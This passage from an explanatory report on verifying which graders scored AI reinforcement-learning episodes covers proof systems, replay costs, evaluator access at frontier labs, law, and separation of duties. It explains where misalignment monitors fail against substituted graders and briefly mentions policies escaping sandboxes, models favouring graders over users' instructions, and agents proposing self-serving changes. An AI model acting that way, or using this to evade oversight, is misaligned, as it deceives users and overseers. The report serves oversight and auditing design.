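4. The auditor picks a step at random. The developer reruns it and proves that sampled results follow from the specification and match both sets of hashes.

The network device matters because the developer produces all the other evidence. Without it, the developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened. The strongest version is a physical tap that the auditor owns. A programmable network card that signs its own measurements would be easier to install, but the auditor would have to trust its firmware. Neither would record traffic between GPUs inside the same server. Engineers still need a reliable way to match the bytes sent over the network to the numbers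 in the calculation.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add roughly 2–10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, and that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. Neither figure comes from a working system. Most of the added cost comes from making training exactly repeatable, which slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs by 1.6–8.2%. The cost could be much higher for a developer that splits individual layers across GPUs, because existing settings that make communication between those GPUs repeatable reduce its bandwidth by 64–89%.

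*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that the spot-checking system in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, which also commits to intermediate results, slows fine-tuning by 11–36%.

The estimate of 2–10% also excludes the proofs. By the proposal's figures, proving one complete step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours, even though the proof checks only a sample of the entries in each large matrix. The method also depends on a proof of backpropagation, the part of training that calculates how to change each weight. Nobody had demonstrated such a proof for a full language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this their riskiest milestone and say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

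### What reinforcement learning adds

The proposal covers the initial training on text, where the data exists before the run begins. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own training data, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list the extension as an open problem. The developer would have to do four more things:

- commit to the random seeds and sampling settings, so that each episode is reproducible
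- prove that the committed policy, run with that seed, wrote the logged episode
- commit to the reference model, the frozen copy that many algorithms use to keep the policy from drifting too far
- commit to the source of the reward

A rule, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution, can go directly into the specification. A reward model is harder to include, because its training would need a separate commitment and its scores would need proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore recommend starting with rule-based rewards for mathematics and code. In the example run, starting there would leave out the reward model and the AI judge, which together score 80% of the episodes.

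Signed scores may avoid the computation needed to prove what a grader did. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) show that zero-knowledge proofs can't cover all calculations that depend on outside answers, such as a human judgment or a laboratory result, but can if the outside source signs each answer. Similarly, a proof of the training update could take a grader's signed score as an input and check only the signature. The auditor would then have to trust whatever protects the signing key.

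### What each method asks the auditor to trust

| Method | What the auditor has to trust | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ledgers at both ends | The trainer used the rewards it recorded receiving | Median 3% of training time on the pendulum task |
| Recomputed advantages | The trainer used the advantages it logged | Seconds of computing |
| Rerun updates | The machine that does the rerun | About $11 per update in the example run |
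| Verde | At least one trainer is honest | At least double the computing, plus slower arithmetic |
| Attested trainer | The chip makers and whoever holds the machines | 10–13% on eight GPUs |
| Zero-knowledge proposal | The cryptography, the public checking program and the network device | 2–10% of training (an estimate), plus the proofs |

All of these methods start from the committed scores, so the auditor still needs replay or receipts to show that the declared grader produced them.

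Rerunning updates is the most practical strong check if the developer will allow the policy's weights on an auditor's machine at the developer's premises. Zero-knowledge proofs are more attractive when this isn't possible, as between rival governments.

### Why proving a reward model's score is expensive

Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, built a system that attaches a proof to each reward model score. On one A100, a model with 1 billion parameters took 49.8 seconds to score a 256-token input and generate the proof. A model with 8 billion parameters took 206.1 seconds for 512 tokens. Checking a proof took 2–5 seconds.

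Proving one fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Xia and colleagues give two reasons. AI chips are fast because they multiply numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while many proof systems use whole numbers of about 256 bits. The prover must also account for every intermediate value, not just the final score. For one step on a 7-billion-parameter model, this meant allocating about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, one layer at a time.

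The prover must also show that it used the committed weights. This took 155 of the 206 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter reward model. In Liao and colleagues' system, the prover has to repeat most of that work for every score, even though the weights never change. But between two versions of their software, the time for this step on 1,024-token inputs fell from 3,802 seconds to 198.

The proof covers a version of the reward model that uses whole-number arithmetic, and this version's scores differ from the original's. On 1,024-token inputs, the 8-billion-parameter model's scores differed by 2.3 points on average, and the two versions ranked the two answers differently in 12 of 200 pairs. A developer could avoid this mismatch by declaring the whole-number version as the grader and training on its scores from the start.

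A proof also has to be tied to the right episode. Liao and colleagues found that an ordinary proof of a model's output remained valid after they attached it to a different request or a different model commitment. Their system rejects both changes, but its proof covers only the steps after the software has turned the text into numbers. The auditor must check separately that those numbers came from the logged episode.

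The fastest proving speed that Xia and colleagues list is 53 tokens per second, which the company Attestable achieved for the output of a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* adds that this is an early result on a single sequence of 16,000 tokens, with the matrix multiplications converted to integer arithmetic.

At that speed, proving the score of a 10,000-token episode would take a little over three minutes. Proving all 4,096,000 reward model scores in the example run would take about 215,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $430,000, compared with about $3,600 to compute the scores. Proving a random sample of 30,000 would be affordable at about $3,100, but replaying the same sample would cost less than $60. The proofs therefore make sense mainly when the developer will not let an auditor's machine run the reward model.

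## Who could carry out such an audit at a frontier developer today?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, is probably the outside organisation closest to being able to run this audit. It has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. But neither arrangement, as published, mentions the servers that return scores or the logs of those scores, so METR would have to ask for access to them.

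### What outside evaluators can examine

Anthropic said on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. The company's examples include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures, as quoted by Syzov (2026) on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

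Earlier terms were much more restrictive. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that embedded evaluators should help assess "training pipelines and processes", a phrase that would naturally include graders. METR has so far published work on a different subject, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For that study, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI usage between August and October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

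OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the agreements' scopes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce gives its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | What it will assess | Access closest to the grading records |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | Checkpoints, episodes and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
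| Apollo Research | Whether training encouraged models to subvert oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of training interventions |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the model's internal activity | None listed |

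None of these scopes lists reward servers, grader weights or logged scores. OpenAI says assessors may receive source code if their evaluation needs it, and this could include the serving path's code. METR's episodes may include their scores, but to replay those scores METR would also need the exact grader inputs and the graders themselves. If OpenAI sent nobody outside the company a commitment to the records during the run, METR could not rule out that someone had since rewritten them.

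Apollo Research's conclusions depend most directly on which grader scored the episodes, because its team has to know what training rewarded to decide whether training encouraged subversion. If the log held the declared grader's scores while the policy trained on others, Apollo could assess the logged rewards correctly and still be wrong about the model. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research reports finding, in earlier work with OpenAI, that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progresses.

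The OpenAI agreements also limit what evaluators can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule on employees' statements would have little effect on a grader audit, because a replayed score is independent evidence.

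Transluce is under a more serious restriction, which bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If a grader audit had the same restriction, the public would learn nothing from it about the graders used to train an unreleased model, even if that model helped train its successors.

These terms are still an improvement on those OpenAI disclosed a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract excerpts that required evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything and treated every output of an unreleased model as confidential.

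### Monitoring the policy is a different job

OpenAI said in October that it monitors every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. The monitoring system, described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), combines probes that read a model's internal activity with an AI reviewer, automated investigations and human responders. It did not yet cover reinforcement learning runs when researchers from METR and Redwood Research began testing it earlier in the year.

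This kind of monitoring looks for bad behaviour by the model. Suppose the model writes two accurate, polite answers about a politician, one slightly warmer than the other. A monitor has no reason to flag either. If a substitute grader gives a score of 1 to the warmer answer and 0 to the other, the model learns to favour the politician, and each later answer may look just as harmless.

A monitor could still help in some cases. The policy might write in its reasoning that the grader seems to reward praise for this politician, or an AI agent working as an engineer might edit the router's configuration, which a monitor of internal agents could catch. That monitor would miss the same edit if a human employee made it by hand. But valid receipts for every score would not reveal a policy that broke out of its sandbox during an episode, so a developer needs both monitoring and grader attestation.

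### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report critical safety incidents, and to protect whistleblowers. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification, including by people inside the company. The statute counts the computing power used for reinforcement learning towards the threshold that defines a frontier model, but it does not require developers to record a grader's scores or let an outsider replay them.

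New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also centres on published frameworks and incident reports. Neither law requires an independent audit. Illinois's SB 315 requires one every year from 2028, and is the most promising of the three for an auditor of graders. But its main duties concern the developer's safety practices as a whole, and an annual audit of a company would cover far less than every score in a run.

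An auditor might request more than these laws spell out, and the strength of the case would depend on what the developer had promised. If the developer promises in its published framework only to guard its weights against insiders, the auditor could reasonably ask who can change a grader, since substituting a grader is one way to modify the weights without permission. The case for seeing raw scores would be weaker. If the developer promises that only declared graders score its training runs, the auditor would have good reason to ask for the log, the committed roots and a replay. Such a promise would also carry legal weight in California, where SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about compliance with a framework.

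Developers could make that promise without waiting for legislation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. That documentation would be a good place to declare the graders. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims.

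Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. That concern applies to claims like "this model is safe", but the claim that a declared grader scored every episode is much narrower, and replay can test it. Confirming that claim would not show an auditor whether the grader rewarded the right things.

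### Dividing the duties

Most of the technical checks fail if one person holds too many powers.

| Power | Who should hold it | What a training engineer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a grader or its configuration | An engineer proposes the change and someone on another team approves it | Install a substitute alone |
| Using the signing keys | Protected hardware, or a security team if there is none | Sign a substitute's scores |
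| Keeping the committed roots | The auditor and a second outside organisation | Rewrite the log and replace the roots |
| Drawing the sample | The auditor, using a public random number | Arrange for the sampled episodes to be honest |
| Running the replay | The auditor | Make the replay return the logged scores |
| Receiving the results | Management and a committee of the board | Bury a mismatch |

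The approval rule should let an on-call engineer restart a failed server alone, at any hour, with weights and settings that are already on the approved list. Any other change should wait for the second person, and the software can queue the episodes in the meantime. If an AI agent proposes the change, a person should approve it rather than another copy of the same model, which might share whatever goal led to the proposal.

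When the suspect is an executive, it matters that the auditor can report to a board committee. Under OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce, for example, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access directly to the committee.

The main weakness of current arrangements is who would control the computer used for the replay. METR's staff at Anthropic use company laptops, and OpenAI supplies the devices and infrastructure for Transluce's staff. This is sensible for reading confidential documents, but a replay would then run on a machine controlled by the company whose insider the auditor is trying to catch. Transluce may use some of its own tools, but a tool can't be trusted if someone else controls the computer it runs on. The auditor should therefore build the replay machine itself,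 or pick one at random from the developer's stock and install software it has checked.

### Secrets, user data, delay and cost

Developers have a strong case for keeping the raw records in-house, since a competitor could learn from both the graders and the episodes. Outside evaluators are also targets for attackers. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later tried, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. Before either incident, METR (2026) had described fairly strict controls in a February note on confidentiality, including a list of programs permitted on its computers and extra encryption for some sensitive material. Even with such controls, 30,000 episodes from a frontier model are safer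 if they stay with the developer.

A replay on the developer's premises addresses most of this concern, because the auditor can leave with very little information. Thirty thousand replays without a mismatch put an upper limit of about 0.01% on the substitution rate. That limit depends on the sample size, so the auditor can publish it without revealing how many episodes the run contained, which competitors could use to estimate the developer's compute.

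Secret evidence makes a study hard for others to check, as METR's study of research speed at Anthropic shows. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the UK House of Commons, asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4 but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) asked the same day for a confidential copy instead, arguing that a reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a committee.

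A grader audit would require less redaction, but the public would still have to trust whoever ran the replay. Based on Byrne's distinction, a partial remedy may be to let a public body repeat part of the replay on site under the same confidentiality rules.

A developer that redacts the report should label each redaction with a reason and let the auditor comment. In March, METR (2026) commented on five redactions in Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that publishing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. It also noted that one passage labelled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property.

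User data needs a different solution, because some training prompts may come from real conversations. Anthropic has let research groups study roughly 250,000 Claude conversations each by giving them only aggregate results, not raw transcripts, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. Aggregate results are enough to study how people use a model, but reproducing a score requires the whole episode. If these episodes were left out of the sample, an insider could give them false scores without being detected. It is better to have the offline machine replay them unread, and have a person read only the ones that fail, after the developer has masked names and other identifying details.

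Delay depends mostly on the contract between the auditor and the developer. Transluce can request more access during its six weeks at OpenAI, but OpenAI decides each request, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. An auditor of graders could lose weeks waiting for such decisions, so the two sides should agree before the run starts on which records the auditor will receive and how quickly. The replay itself need not delay training, because it can keep pace with the run.

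The computing costs very little, so nearly all the expense is staff. METR's study of research speed took about 28 person-weeks, and Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Either amount of staff time would probably be enough to audit one run, if the developer had kept the right records from its first step. Much of the work in the first audit would be building a faithful copy of the grading system, which later audits could reuse.

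### Is the auditor independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted METR.

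METR does publish uncomfortable findings. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A grader audit also depends less on the auditor's judgment than a risk review does. A public random number determines which episodes are checked, and a second auditor with the same roots can repeat the replay and compare the counts.

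The developer could still revoke the auditor's access. A contract that runs until the end of training would help, as would a law giving the auditor a right to the records. In the meantime, a developer could announce that it sends a root to two outside organisations every day. If it stopped, both organisations would know by the next morning and would be free to say so publicly.
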